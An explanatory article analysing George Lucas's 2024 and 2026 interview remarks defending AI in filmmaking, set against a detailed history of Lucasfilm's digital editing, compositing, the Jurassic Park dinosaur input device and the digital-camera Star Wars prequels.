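# George Lucas on AI and the history of digital cinema

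## What Lucas said about AI and when

George Lucas is an American film director, screenwriter and producer, best known for creating *Star Wars*. In July 2026 the film and arts magazine A Rabbit's Foot published an interview in which he defended artificial intelligence in filmmaking, called it progress, and likened its opponents to people who would have kept the horse and buggy. News outlets in several countries reported the remarks within days. They drew interest largely because Lucas had spent decades persuading a reluctant film industry to replace photographic film with computers. The interviewer, Andy Hazel, presented Lucas's view of AI as an extension of that campaign.

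Lucas grew up on a walnut ranch in Modesto, California, and planned to race cars for a living until he crashed just after his high-school graduation, according to Quinzaine des cinéastes' *George Lucas*. He studied film at the University of Southern California and made his name with *THX 1138* (1971), *American Graffiti* (1973) and *Star Wars* (1977). No existing company could supply the effects he wanted for *Star Wars*, so in 1975 he founded Industrial Light and Magic (ILM), which grew into one of the world's leading visual-effects houses. Between 1999 and 2005 he directed three *Star Wars* prequels, which he used to promote digital cameras and digital projection. In 2012 he sold his production company, Lucasfilm, to Disney for $4 billion in cash and stock, as Fortune (2024) reported, and ILM went with it. He has not directed a film since 2005. In recent years he has worked mainly on the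 Lucas Museum of Narrative Art in Los Angeles, which he founded with his wife, Mellody Hobson. He therefore speaks about AI with long experience of film technology, but has no production of his own on which to use it.

Digital cinema means shooting, editing, finishing or projecting films with digital files instead of photographic film. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing works and produces new images, video, sound or text from them. It can turn a written description into a shot of something that was never in front of a camera, whereas a digital camera, like a film camera, records the light that reaches it. Lucas spoke only of "AI" and did not say which kind he meant. The A.V. Club pointed out that this leaves a lot open. Filmmakers already use tools as modest as Respeecher, a voice-conversion program that adjusted the actors' Hungarian in *The Brutalist* (2024), while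 other people feed whole blockbusters through generators, and someone who accepts the first use may well object to the second.

### The passage in A Rabbit's Foot

Hazel's feature in A Rabbit's Foot, *The Last Picture Show*, is mainly a profile of Lucas and his museum. Two paragraphs near the end discuss AI, with fewer than 150 words of direct quotation. Everything the press later attributed to Lucas on the subject comes from either those quotes or Hazel's sentences around them, and the two are worth distinguishing.

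The paragraph before them concerns digital film. Lucas sits with other directors on the Film Foundation, which preserves old films, and he imitated the ones who swear that they will never shoot digitally because *Lawrence of Arabia* (1962) was shot on film. He answered them that cinema is the moving image: "It's not a technology, it's an idea." Hazel introduces this exchange by writing that Lucas regards digital tools as part of the "natural evolution" of an art form, and begins the next paragraph by writing that the argument "extends to artificial intelligence". Both phrases are Hazel's. Lucas may well have made that connection in conversation, but none of the quotations the magazine prints links AI to digital film, so a reader cannot tell whether he did or whether Hazel put two separate answers side by side.

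Lucas began his remarks on AI by saying, "Artificial intelligence means it's much easier for us to make movies." He then imagined someone who prefers the horse and buggy complaining that cars break down, need petrol and will soon become tanks that kill people. "There's nothing you can do about it," Lucas concluded, raising his hands. "That's progress, it's the future."

Hazel pressed him and reports that Lucas acknowledged the risks but insisted that AI "can provide its own solutions". No quotation shows which risks he acknowledged. His quoted words are considerably narrower than Hazel's summary and cover only recognising a fake and tracing its origin. He said AI can tell people "when something is fake and where it came from", whereas humans cannot, because "we're not that smart".

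Retellings broadened Lucas's remark. PetaPixel's *George Lucas Says ‘There’s Nothing You Can Do About AI’* (2026) reported it as the view that AI is "capable of solving its own problems", and the shortest version was that AI can regulate itself. Both go well beyond what he said. A program that flags a forged video doesn't help an effects artist whose job has gone, or a director whose films a company has copied to train a model. Lucas also made his point conditional on somebody wanting such a program ("If you want AI that tells you..."), which leaves the decision to build and use it with people. He then told Hazel, "You're responsible for what you say and what you do," and added that anyone who does something illegal should face punishment. That hardly fits the idea of self-regulation, because punishment requires a law and somebody to enforce it, neither of which the software provides.

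The sentence "Whatever you do, you should be recognised" is also ambiguous. Lucas may have meant identification, so that the law can find whoever made something. That reading fits the sentence on punishment just before it and his earlier remark about where a fake came from. He may also have meant credit, which he feels strongly about. He told the magazine Vulture in 2026 that he had worked with hundreds of illustrators and "they never get credit for anything", a remark that Cosmic Book News' *George Lucas Takes On Art Snobs* repeated, and in 1988 he testified before the US Senate in favour of filmmakers' rights over their work. The words "whatever you do" favour identification, since they cover bad conduct as well as good, but Hazel printed no follow-up question that would settle it. Rules on identification would mainly concern the person who makes or publishes a video, while rules on credit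 could also cover the artists from whose work the program learned.

### The Brut interview

Lucas had already made the comparison with cars at the Cannes Film Festival in May 2024, in a ten-minute interview with the French online outlet Brut. A little over halfway through, the presenter, Augustin Trapenard, asked him about AI in filmmaking. According to Bold Entrance's *George Lucas Thinks Filmmakers Need to Embrace Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lucas began by describing how ILM had changed special effects, first with the miniatures, stop motion and motion-control cameras (which can repeat exactly the same movement as often as needed) of *Star Wars*, and later with the digital effects of *Jurassic Park* (1993). Then he turned to the question, saying "we've been using it for 25 years, and it's not AI". He explained that ILM had used digital technology, much of which it had pioneered.

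Lucas then called AI "inevitable", according to a report by the entertainment site IGN, preserved in the forum thread *George Lucas thinks artificial intelligence in filmmaking is inevitable*. He said resisting it was like declaring that cars would never work and that everyone should "stick with the horses". People are free to say so, he said, "but that isn't the way the world works".

This earlier interview supplies the link missing from the quotations in A Rabbit's Foot. Asked about AI, Lucas answered with the history of ILM, and the interview gives his answer directly after the question. He also conceded, without prompting, that the earlier work was "not AI". The concession is easy to miss because the sentence is so loose. "It" seems to refer first to AI and then to digital technology in general, and his figure of 25 years leads back to 1999, the year of the first prequel, although *Jurassic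 Park* had come out six years before that. He evidently thinks that the two technologies differ but that the difference does not change the outcome.

Lucas changed the comparison between Brut and A Rabbit's Foot. To Brut, he described an objector who wrongly predicts that cars will not work. The objector in A Rabbit's Foot has the facts right, since cars did break down and burn fuel, and armies did build tanks. In that version, Lucas says that the new machine's faults, even lethal ones, will not stop people from using it, and he no longer promises that it will turn out well. He also added the word "progress", which he does not use in the reported parts of the Brut answer and which makes the later version sound more approving than its list of complaints warrants.

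### Four claims and a remark

Taken together, the two interviews contain four claims, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

The continuity claim is that AI is a further step in the development that produced digital filmmaking. Lucas came closest to saying this himself when he spoke to Brut. In A Rabbit's Foot, the claim rests on Hazel's framing. What happened when editing, effects, cameras and cinemas went digital is direct evidence for or against it. Almost any new tool resembles the previous one in some way, so the claim is persuasive only if generative AI resembles the earlier tools in the respects that decided how they spread and whom they affected.

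Lucas said in both interviews, in nearly the same terms, that nothing can be done about the arrival of AI. This could mean only that the technology exists and some filmmakers will use it, which few of his critics would dispute. It could also mean that studios, unions, audiences and legislators have no say in how far its use goes or on what conditions, and his phrase "nothing you can do" suggests this broader reading. But when he spoke to Brut, Hollywood had only recently come out of long strikes by writers and actors in which AI had been a major obstacle to agreement, according to Bold Entrance. Those unions were bargaining over the terms of its use, not trying to abolish it.

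The remedy claim is that AI can tell people what is fake and where it came from. It is the most technical of the four claims and the easiest to check, as long as it is kept as narrow as Lucas made it. A program might do one of these things without the other, since a file can show signs of artificial origin without revealing who made it.

Lucas's responsibility claim is that people answer for what they do, and that the law should punish them if it is illegal. The principle is hard to dispute, but its practical effect depends on what the law forbids. Lucas did not discuss that, or how responsibility divides when one company trains a program, a customer writes the instructions and a third party distributes the result.

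Most of the support Lucas gave for the inevitability claim comes from the continuity claim. Digital cinema became standard, and if AI is the same kind of change, that history is a reason to expect AI to become standard too. The other two claims are about the harm AI may do once it is in use, and they could hold even if the analogy with digital film failed.

Lucas's remark that AI makes films "much easier" to make stands apart from these. He did not say that AI would make films better. The remark fits his explanation, elsewhere in Hazel's feature, of why he built up technology businesses: "I just wanted the equipment." By "us" he presumably means filmmakers like himself, who have a picture in their heads and need the means to put it on screen. People who make their living supplying those means may see the same ease as a threat.

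### When Lucas spoke to Hazel

Lucas may have made the remarks two years before they were published, but most of the coverage treated them as new. Digital Camera World's *I grew up idolizing George Lucas*, for example, called them his "latest take on AI".

Hazel opens on a mild morning in Cannes, "not long after" Lucas has received an honorary Palme d'Or from Francis Ford Coppola. Lucas received that prize in 2024, at the closing ceremony of the 77th festival, which Festival de Cannes' *George Lucas Honorary Palme d’or* announced for Saturday 25 May. Hazel was writing about that year's festival, since A Rabbit's Foot carries his review of its opening film. He also quotes a line Lucas delivered to "the Cannes audience", and Offaly Independent's *George Lucas says perseverance is key to filmmaking* describes Lucas addressing an audience there the day before the ceremony.

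Other details date from later. Hazel gives Lucas's age as "now 81". Lucas turned 80 on 14 May 2024, so he was 81 from mid-May 2025 to mid-May 2026. Hazel also writes that two senior curators have left the museum in recent months and that its opening is "less than a year away". In July 2025 the museum had given only the year, 2026, according to *The Circle Is Now Complete* (Sandell, 2025) on ILM's website. It announced the exact date, 22 September 2026, in a statement that November (Lucas Museum, 2025). When the feature appeared in July 2026, the opening was about two months away, so "less than a year" would have been an odd description. Hazel most likely finished the text between November 2025 and May 2026, building it around a conversation he had recorded earlier.

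Film Stories' *George Lucas on AI* instead places the interview at Cannes in May 2026, but gives no source. That date fits badly. The 2026 festival began on 12 May, so Lucas was 81 for only its first two days. The honorary Palme on opening night went to Peter Jackson, according to Daily Sabah's *Cannes Film Festival opens 1st day with tribute, politics, debate* (2026), and Lucas had received his own two years earlier. A meeting in May 2025 would fit his age better, though "not long after" would then have to mean a year later.

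Hazel may have spoken to Lucas twice and taken the AI remarks from a second conversation, but he mentions only one. He describes Lucas raising his hands during the answer about AI, which suggests they met in person, and Cannes is the only meeting place he names. The overlap with the Brut interview also suggests that the remarks date from Cannes. In both, Lucas defined cinema as the art of the moving image, recalled colleagues (Martin Scorsese among them) who had thought him wrong about digital film, and brought up horses and cars. This is weaker evidence than the Palme d'Or, because people repeat their favourite lines for years. Neither Hazel nor the magazine appears to have said publicly when the conversation took place. May 2024 remains the best supported date, but it is not proven.

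If Lucas met Hazel within days of talking to Brut, the two interviews record one opinion from one festival, and their agreement is not evidence that he has tested the view and kept it over two years. He would also have been talking about the technology of 2024. At the time of the festival, OpenAI had shown its video generator Sora to the public but had not yet released it. The company had scrapped the project by the time the feature came out, as Film Stories noted.

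### Reception

Reports of the remarks spread in mid-July 2026, and few were friendly. Gizmodo's *George Lucas Is Pro AI, Which Shouldn’t Be a Surprise* found his position unsurprising because he had always embraced new technology, but doubted that he understood the implications. Euronews' *George Lucas says AI is ‘the future’ of filmmaking* (2026) joked that someone had "turned to the dark side". Film Stories found the remarks depressing but read them as more resignation than endorsement, a distinction many headlines missed. A self-described admirer at Digital Camera World rejected what he called Lucas's passive stance, and PC Gamer objected that AI differs from a digital camera because of the material used to train it. The A.V. Club called the part about fakes "a bit confusing" and replied that many people are quickly learning to spot AI-made material. Several writers contrasted Lucas with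 Christopher Nolan, who was publicly sceptical of AI at the same time. Dunn's *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* (2026) focused on the contrast, and Film Stories quoted Nolan as saying that he had never seen investors take up a technology so eagerly and the public reject it so thoroughly.

Lucas does not seem to have answered any of this. He had an obvious opportunity in early September, when he showed reporters round the museum before its opening on 22 September. Oman Observer's *George Lucas unveils art galaxy at his new LA museum* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report of that preview, quotes him on the difficulty of the project, on illustrators and on the power of shared stories to hold a society together, but contains nothing from him about AI.

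## Computers in editing and visual effects at Lucasfilm

Lucas answered Brut's question about AI with the history of ILM's special effects. He could just as well have cited film editing, where he set out to replace tape and glue with a computer more than a decade before *Jurassic Park*. The film industry eventually adopted computers for both, but Lucas's own editing machine did not succeed, and the change in effects hurt some of the people who had built ILM's reputation.

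### Cutting film and cutting a list

An editor of photographic film works on a positive copy, the workprint, and leaves the negative untouched until the end. To join two shots, the editor cuts both strips and tapes or glues the ends together. The leftover pieces, called trims, hang in a bin. If the director later wants six more frames of a smile, an assistant has to find the right strip among hundreds for the editor to splice back in. In a history of its editing machine, Lucasfilm (2021) recalled that Lucas called this a "19th century process" and felt that it limited his freedom. While editing *The Empire Strikes Back* in 1980, he told his assistant editor Duwayne Dunham that one day they would have "a digital trim bin", according to *Digital Dreamcatcher*, Kunkes's article about Michael Rubin's book on Lucasfilm's early computer work.

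In 1979 Lucas set up a computer group, later the Computer Division, under the computer scientist Ed Catmull, who recruited Ralph Guggenheim to help run a project to build a nonlinear editing system. In nonlinear editing, the editor can reach and move any shot immediately, without recutting or recopying the rest. Television editors already used computers to control videotape, but a tape machine has to wind to each shot, just as a film editor has to wind through a reel. Guggenheim's team chose laserdiscs, video discs about the size of a long-playing record, because a player can jump to any frame on them. After four years of trial and error, the team had a working system, EditDroid.

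An EditDroid room in 1993 held six to ten laserdisc players, according to *Digital Offline Video Editing* (Robley, 1993), a survey for the magazine *American Cinematographer*. Technicians copied the film to video and then to discs, each of which held 30 minutes. The editor marked the first and last frame of a shot, and the computer stored the two frame numbers as a line in a list. To play the cut, the computer sent one player to the start of the first shot and, while that shot ran, cued another player to the start of the second. The technicians made two sets of discs from the same footage so that the machine could dissolve between shots on the same disc. The editor could reorder a scene without cutting anything, because the computer rearranged the lines of the list.

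The list was useful only if its edits could be matched to the original film. Film runs at 24 frames a second and American video at about 30, so frame 900 on a disc is not frame 900 on the reel. Lucasfilm's programmers wrote a database, Sybil, that matched the time code on the video with the numbers printed along the edge of the film. Kunkes describes it as the first relational database between the two. The computer could then turn a finished edit into a cut list, which a negative cutter used to find where to cut the original film. A programme that would stay on video could use the time codes instead. EditDroid used digital technology mainly to keep track of the pictures, which were stored on the laserdiscs as analogue video. The computer found, ordered and counted them but did not store or change them.

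Film editors advised on the design, and Robley thought the machine looked more like a flatbed editing table than a desktop computer. It had a separate workstation for the assistant because, as its general manager Bob Coleman said, one person does not make a feature film. With too few players, the computer could not cue the shots fast enough to play a whole sequence, so the editor had to record parts of the cut on tape. After any later change, the editor had to record again from that point to the next cut. A room cost $2,000 a week to rent, and each disc cost $90.

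Lucasfilm showed EditDroid at the National Association of Broadcasters' convention in 1984, using footage from *Return of the Jedi*. Its imposing console earned the nickname "Death Star". It attracted few customers. Rubin, who taught editors to use the machine in the 1980s, says that 24 were built and that its main competitor, the Montage, did only slightly better. According to Lucasfilm's history, the price, the wariness of some editors and the difficulty of storing enough footage at good quality hurt sales.

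Lucas then used EditDroids on his own television series, *The Young Indiana Jones Chronicles*, which began in 1992. The Dutch editor Edgar Burcksen installed them in the basement of the main house at Skywalker Ranch, Lucas's headquarters in California. Many film editors were then sceptical or even fearful of computers, according to Lucasfilm's *Edgar Burcksen, Pioneering Digital Editor, Passes Away*, but Burcksen welcomed them. His team shot on 16-millimetre film, then used computers to edit the pictures and sound and make simple visual effects, without going back to film.

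In April 1993 Lucas told reporters that digital production could cut costs by as much as 90 per cent and that *Young Indiana Jones* cost a tenth of what comparable programmes did, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The Force Is Still With Him*. These figures are difficult to believe, because the crew filmed on four continents and editing machines don't reduce the cost of flights, actors or sets. He was also speaking at an event he had called to promote his companies. In the same talk he predicted, much more accurately, that within a few years filmmakers would convert film to digital form straight after shooting and do all the remaining work on computers. His unreliable cost estimates are a reason for caution about his claim that AI makes films "much easier" to make.

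Lucasfilm sold EditDroid in 1993 to Avid Technology, a Massachusetts company that absorbed the work into Media Composer, a system it was already developing. Rubin dates the rapid adoption of nonlinear editing to the same year. In 1997 Walter Murch won an Academy Award for *The English Patient*, which he had cut on an Avid, and Rubin took this as the moment the method became respectable. He also considered the 1984 EditDroid, with its timeline running across the screen, an almost perfect model of the editing software of 2005.

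Although Lucas's product failed, most of the profession eventually adopted nonlinear editing, a method that many of its members had distrusted. That supports him on one point, but it gives less support to the broad claim of inevitability. Lucas's announcement did not cause the change. Editors and studios held off for about nine years, until the machines were good enough and cheap enough, and then bought a different one. Even after they switched, an editor still chose every cut, from footage that somebody had shot.

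### From the optical printer to digital compositing

The first use of electronics in visual effects was to control the movement of the camera. For *Star Wars*, ILM built a motion-control rig, the Dykstraflex, that could repeat the same camera move. One pass along a model spaceship might record the hull and the next the glow of the engines, and the two would fit together later. Each ship, star field and laser blast was still on its own strip of film, and ILM had to combine them.

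That was the job of the optical printer, a projector facing a camera. *The History of the Optical Printer* (Edwards, 2021) traces the machine back to the 1910s. To put a spaceship in front of stars, the operator projected the star field and rephotographed it through a mask, or matte, that left a ship-shaped area of the new negative unexposed. The operator then wound the negative back and ran the film of the ship through the projector with the opposite mask, exposing only that area. If the two masks were slightly out of line, a dark or bright edge showed around the ship. Each round of copying also softened the picture. To limit this softening, ILM shot its effects on VistaVision, an older format with a larger frame, and revived a VistaVision printer from the 1950s to combine them.

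The work was slow and easy to spoil. For the Disneyland ride *Star Tours*, which opened in 1987, two operators, Jon Alexander and Don Clark, combined about 60 pieces of film into one shot of a spacecraft flying through icy comets. The busiest space battle in *Return of the Jedi* had needed just over half as many. Alexander recalled in Seastrom (2024), *ILM Celebrates the Career of Compositing Supervisor Jon Alexander*, that the job took 24 hours and that they worked in 12-hour shifts because they could not switch the printer off. If the motors cooled, the machine might settle slightly out of line with the layers already exposed. Even so, ILM put more than 1,000 shots of *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* (1988) through its printers, according to Cartoon Brew's *Who Framed Roger Rabbit Hits 30*.

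Compositing means combining separately made picture elements into one image. Digital compositing does with arithmetic what the printer did with light. A scanner turns each frame into a grid of pixels, and the computer stores every pixel as numbers for red, green and blue. A fourth number, alpha, replaces the mask. It gives the share of the pixel that the foreground covers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For each colour, the computer then calculates

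C = aF + (1 − a)B

where F is the foreground value, B the background value, a the alpha and C the result. Suppose that the edge of a spaceship's wing covers a quarter of a pixel, so that a = 0.25. If the wing has a red value of 200 and the sky behind it a red value of 80, the result is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 80 = 50 + 60 = 110. The pixel gets a blend of wing and sky, and the viewer sees a smooth edge instead of a jagged one.

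Alvy Ray Smith and Catmull devised this formula in 1977 at the New York Institute of Technology, before Catmull joined Lucasfilm. In 1980 Wallace and the computer scientist Marc Levoy, at the animation studio Hanna-Barbera, extended it to cases where the background is also partly transparent. Levoy, who had helped to develop a similar system for cartoons, gave this history in a note on Wallace (1981), *Merging and Transformation of Raster Images for Cartoon Animation*. Writers often credit the formula to *Compositing Digital Images* by two Lucasfilm researchers, Porter and Duff (1984), who described it there as "well used".

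Porter and Duff improved on this by multiplying the foreground by its alpha in advance. The computer stores the wing's red value as 50 instead of 200, and the sum becomes 50 + 0.75 × 80, which is again 110. This saves a multiplication every time somebody uses the picture, and it lets the computer treat alpha exactly like a colour. A group of layers can therefore be combined into a single new layer. If a wisp of smoke with an alpha of 0.5 and a stored red value of 20 is placed in front of the wing, the two together have a red value of 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 45 and an alpha of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Over the sky, that gives 45 + 0.375 × 80 = 75. Adding the wing to the sky first and then the smoke gives the same result, 20 + 0.5 × 110 = 75.

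Because the two routes agree, an artist can finish a foreground once and try it against ten different skies. Porter and Duff wanted this freedom for a practical reason. They compared a picture to a computer program, in which a mistake in one part should not force anybody to rebuild the whole. Alexander described the difference from the operator's side. On the printer, he had to put the filters in exactly the same order every time, and he might turn on the darkroom light only to find that he had left the film can open. On a computer he could press "Undo". (The same ease later let Lucas rework his original *Star Wars* films for their Special Editions.)

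Besides the editing machine, Lucasfilm's Computer Division produced a digital sound system, early methods for motion blur and surface texture, and the Pixar Image Computer, which Ohio State University's *CG Production Companies* describes as a machine for compositing. Lucas had never meant to manufacture equipment, and in 1986 he sold the computer-graphics team to Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, for $10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucas Film Innovations Spawn Varied Ventures*. The team became Pixar, which released the first fully computer-animated feature, *Toy Story*, in 1995 and sold its rendering software to the rest of the industry. Bob Doris, who had helped manage the division, said that it had been "10 years ahead of the commercial reality" and that its inventions came nowhere near covering their costs.

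ILM, meanwhile, went on hiring people for its optical printers. Alexander started there in 1986, the year of the sale and two years after Porter and Duff published their paper. The company retired its 1950s printer in 1993, when the machine still worked, so ILM's hiring in 1986 was a poor guide to the future of optical work. Lucas owned the best optical department in the business for most of a decade, and at first he also owned the research group whose methods would make it obsolete.

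### Jurassic Park and the dinosaur input device

Steven Spielberg, the director of *Jurassic Park*, at first planned to use puppets for the shots of whole dinosaurs in motion. Phil Tippett, who had worked on ILM's films for years and ran his own studio in Berkeley, would animate them by stop motion, in which an animator moves a puppet slightly, photographs one frame, and moves it again. The result tends to look jerky because the puppet is still in each frame and lacks the blur of a moving animal. ILM's programmer Brian Knep was working on software to add that blur. Meanwhile, a few of his colleagues were secretly building a dinosaur entirely on the computer.

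They showed Spielberg a test, and he chose computer animation. Tippett was in the room, and when asked how he felt, he replied, "I feel extinct." Spielberg put the line in the film, as Tippett recalled in befores & afters' *The oral history of the Dinosaur Input Device* (2020). Tippett's staff heard the news in April 1992. By then, the animator Randal Dutra had spent five months on the film, working out how a tyrannosaur and a raptor should walk, run and behave. Craig Hayes, who also worked at the studio, said that the preparations for stop motion "evaporated literally overnight".

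The team kept its place on the film because ILM did not have enough computer animators, and few of those available had made anything resembling a living animal. Tippett remembered computer animation as a field of flying logos and cartoons. His animators had spent years studying how heavy bodies move, but some had hardly used a mouse, and Hayes saw them watching their hand instead of the cursor. There was no time to train them, so Tippett's studio, ILM and Rick Sayre, an engineer from Pixar, built a tool that the animators already knew how to use.

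The dinosaur input device was a metal skeleton about three feet long with a sensor on every joint. In *Dinosaur Input Device*, Knep, Hayes and colleagues (1995) explain that each joint spun a small striped disc past a light detector as it turned, and the electronics counted the stripes to measure the turn to within a third of a degree. The sensors recorded only changes, so every session began with the skeleton in a stiff, square pose that counted as zero. The animator bent it into position by hand, and about a second later a computer dinosaur appeared on screen in the same pose, over the footage that Spielberg had shot. The animator pressed a key to save the pose and moved on to the next frame. At first, some animators ran out of the way after pressing the key, as they had when working with a real camera.

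The two skeletons did not match exactly. Most of the metal joints bent in one direction, while every joint in the computer model could turn in all three. The software therefore started from the hips and let small errors build up towards the nose and the tip of the tail. Dutra recalled that the computer dinosaur's snout ended in a different place from the metal one's, so the team glued a piece of wooden dowel to the metal skull to remind them where the computer model's snout would be when the animal bit something.

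Knep and colleagues reported that the film had 52 shots with computer animation and that the animators made 15 of them with the device, including most of the tyrannosaur's attack on the cars and the raptors' hunt through the kitchen. They described the device as "rock solid", but the people who used it remembered more trouble. Hayes said that electrical noise from nearby motors could make a leg on the screen shoot out sideways. Dutra lost finished tests, and he felt that technicians had dulled some of his timing when they smoothed the movements afterwards. Adam Valdez, who ran the computer systems at Tippett's studio, said that some shots were basically the stop-motion animators' work with a little fixing, but that he and his colleagues had changed others "quite a bit". The count of 15 shots is therefore a fair measure of how often the animators used the device, but it is uncertain how much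 of their work reached the screen.

The device did not last, but it gave its users time to move to computer animation. Dutra was the computer-animation director on the sequel, *The Lost World*, which used none of the skeletons, and he shared an Oscar nomination for it. Tippett's studio adapted the idea for the giant insects of *Starship Troopers* (1997). The studio built four stations but found animators for only three, partly because other productions had hired the San Francisco area's stop-motion animators. Most of the film's 11 or so animators used a mouse and keyboard. Trey Stokes, who supervised them, said that during the film the studio went from a stop-motion company that "dabbled" in computer graphics to a full computer-graphics house.

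Lucasfilm now cites this episode as a model for AI. Rob Bredow, a senior executive there, told the story in a talk that also covered ILM's own experiments with AI, and summed up the lesson as "we've been here before" (*TED 2025*, Bredow's 2025 account of the talk). The precedent is real, but Bredow did not stress that it depended on ILM needing what Tippett's animators knew. In 1992 the computer could draw a dinosaur but could not work out how it should move. The animators could, so ILM built a way for them to work with the computer.

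### What happened to the people

Tippett's animators were a small group at a separate company. The change inside ILM was larger and took longer. Janet Lewin, now the head of ILM, said at a live recording of the company's podcast in 2025 that when she joined in the mid-1990s, ILM had a couple of hundred people, most of whom worked in the model shop or on the stage.

Model makers still had plenty of work after computer graphics arrived. John Knoll, a visual-effects supervisor on the prequels, believes that *The Phantom Menace* (1999) used more miniature work than the three original *Star Wars* films combined. There were too many shots for the computer department, so he gave the model makers whatever they could do well. For *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), which was also shot with digital cameras, Lucas asked for no miniature environments at all because he wanted to push computer graphics forward.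 Knoll disliked some of the results. When the producers found some money at the end, he had the model makers redo several shots, including an interior of the Jedi Temple that Lucas had already approved, and he thought the sequence looked better for it. Lucas moved work away from the model makers because of where he wanted the company to go, before the quality of the computer images fully justified the change.

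In 2006 ILM sold its physical departments, including the model shop, to a new company called Kerner Optical. Mark Anderson, who had started at ILM as a model maker 18 years earlier, was its chief executive. ILM's president, Chrissie England, explained in StudioDaily's *18-Year ILM Vet Mark Anderson Will Be CEO of New Company* (2006) that because of the shift to digital effects, ILM had been "struggling to keep the talented people" in those departments regularly employed. She hoped that Kerner could offer them steadier work, and ILM gave Kerner some of its own, including shots for *Transformers* and the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film.

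After a few rough years, Kerner closed briefly and new owners took over, according to North Bay Business Journal's *Kerner Optical files for Chapter 11 reorganization*. Their managing partner, Eric Edmeades, blamed that closure on founders who were artists and technicians rather than businessmen, on the writers' strike of 2007–08 and on a threatened actors' strike. In early 2011 Kerner filed for bankruptcy protection with assets of $799,000 and debts of about $4.25 million. It then had a core staff of about 15, plus 60 to 70 people during projects. Edmeades was still optimistic, but the company closed for good that August, according to a forum post, *Too late to fix it in post* (2011). The effects magazine Cinefex, which fxguide quoted, attributed the final closure to the harsh economy and the industry's fading interest in miniatures.

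The Business Journal also wrote that the effects team "elected not to make the move" when ILM left for San Francisco, which makes the departure sound like a choice about where to work. England's 2006 statement, which describes a lack of work, deserves more weight because it was made closer to the event.

Others stayed and learned a new trade. Jean Bolte joined the model shop in 1987 with experience in puppets, costumes and make-up. In the 1990s she moved to digital painting, where she became one of the main users of Viewpaint, ILM's program for painting the surfaces of computer models, and later worked on the digital Yoda. She left after 35 years (ILM, 2023). Alexander, whom ILM had hired for three months, moved from the optical printer to digital compositing and stayed for 38 years. He had an advantage over a sculptor because he had studied engineering and already programmed motion-control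 cameras. He recalled that in the early days "you had to come out of an engineering school just to do anything", and that the film people contributed by knowing what the finished picture should look like.

John Goodson spent 16 years in the model shop and was still at ILM a decade later, according to Creative Bloq's *ILM veterans look back on 40 years of VFX magic*. Lucasfilm's *Star Wars Celebration Honors the ILM Model Shop* (2019) described the traditional shop as "no more", though all except one of the veterans on stage at that event still worked for the company. Goodson and Knoll were about to build miniatures again for the television series *The Mandalorian*, in what Knoll jokingly called a garage operation.

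These careers show that retraining was possible, but not how common it was. Nearly all the accounts come from Lucasfilm and ILM, which write tributes to people who stayed for 35 years rather than to those who left after a bad year. Turnout at the model makers' annual reunion in August 2026 is also a poor measure. About 120 people came, but Sandell (2026), in *Five Decades of Movie Magic and Friendship*, includes guests and some current employees in that number, and former colleagues from many other departments also attend. There is even less evidence for the optical department. ILM retired its printers and Alexander moved to computers, but we can't tell from one career how many other operators did the same.

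Going digital did not guarantee a studio's survival either. Richard Edlund, who had supervised effects at ILM, founded Boss Film Studios and equipped it with at least 60 powerful graphics computers. It closed in 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Special Effects Firm Boss Film Closes Its Doors* reported that its revenue of about $20 million a year was not enough to cover the lease and staff and still leave a profit. The company blamed competition, the cost of its computers and the rising salaries of computer animators.

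Even so, the number of jobs in visual effects grew greatly. The field was almost empty when Lucas founded ILM, but by the mid-1990s perhaps 30 companies were competing for Hollywood's effects work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *George Lucas and Film's Tech Revolution*. ILM had about 3,500 employees in 2025. When Lewin started, a big film had a couple of hundred effects shots, and handling four productions at once was a strain. As tools became cheaper and more flexible, directors asked for far more shots, including kinds that had been impossible before.

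Most of the new jobs, however, went to different people in different places. Masa Narita worked for a Japanese brokerage for more than 20 years, left at 45 to study computer graphics in Hollywood, and eventually built the digital *Millennium Falcon* for *The Force Awakens*. The figures Lewin and her colleague Rob Coleman gave for ILM's studios in Vancouver, London, Sydney and Mumbai add up to about 2,700 people, more than three quarters of the company. A model maker who lost a job at Kerner in 2011 would have had to learn a new trade to return to ILM, and to move abroad for most of the positions it has added.

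## Shooting the Star Wars prequels with digital cameras

By the mid-1990s Lucas could edit and composite on computers, but live-action shots were still recorded on film, and ILM had to scan them before its artists could use them. He wanted a camera that would remove this step, but it was not ready for *The Phantom Menace* (1999), so he shot nearly all of that film on 35-millimetre stock. In August 1998, when he called actors back for extra shots, he recorded some scenes with a digital video camera. Mike Blanchard, who supervised post-production on all three prequels, told Seastrom that this system ran at 30 frames a second and that Lucas meant it as a signal to the industry. In 2002 Lucas told Ron Magid of *American Cinematographer* that nobody could tell which shots were digital. This was weak evidence of the camera's quality, since audiences had no reason to look for a few digital shots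 in a film of more than two hours.

### A video camera that runs at film speed

In late 1995 the prequels' producer, Rick McCallum, bought a Sony Digital Betacam video camera to record behind-the-scenes footage. Larry Thorpe, then a Sony executive, recalls in Definition's *How Star Wars Originally Went Digital (Archives)* that Lucas had test shots from it transferred to film and thought them good enough for a feature in every respect except resolution. At a dinner in autumn 1996, Lucasfilm asked Sony for a high-definition camera that ran at 24 frames a second. Sony seriously doubted it could sell many, but the head of its team agreed that evening.

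Lucas insisted on 24 frames a second because cinemas had used that speed since the early days of sound. American video ran faster and built each frame from two half-pictures taken a moment apart, first the odd lines and then the even lines. Converting that to film blurs movement and loses detail. If the camera takes 24 whole pictures a second, each becomes one frame of film. Blanchard explained that the sensors of the time resolved less than a 35-millimetre negative, so the team had to get the most out of every pixel.

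In return, Lucasfilm agreed to accept the picture filtering and compression that Sony had already chosen for its forthcoming tape format, HDCAM. Lucas said he would avoid debates about specifications and judge test shots on a big screen. Panavision built the lenses. On 10 March 2000, after a last screening at Skywalker Ranch, Lucas committed to shooting *Attack of the Clones* (2002) on the new camera, the HDW-F900. The four main cameras, with serial numbers 00001 to 00004, arrived about a week before filming began in Sydney that June. McCallum has said he had no film cameras in reserve, although the magazine Mix reported that some were on standby in Australia. RedShark News names *Jackpot* (2001) as the first feature shot entirely with digital cameras, but *Attack of the Clones* was the first major Hollywood blockbuster shot that way.

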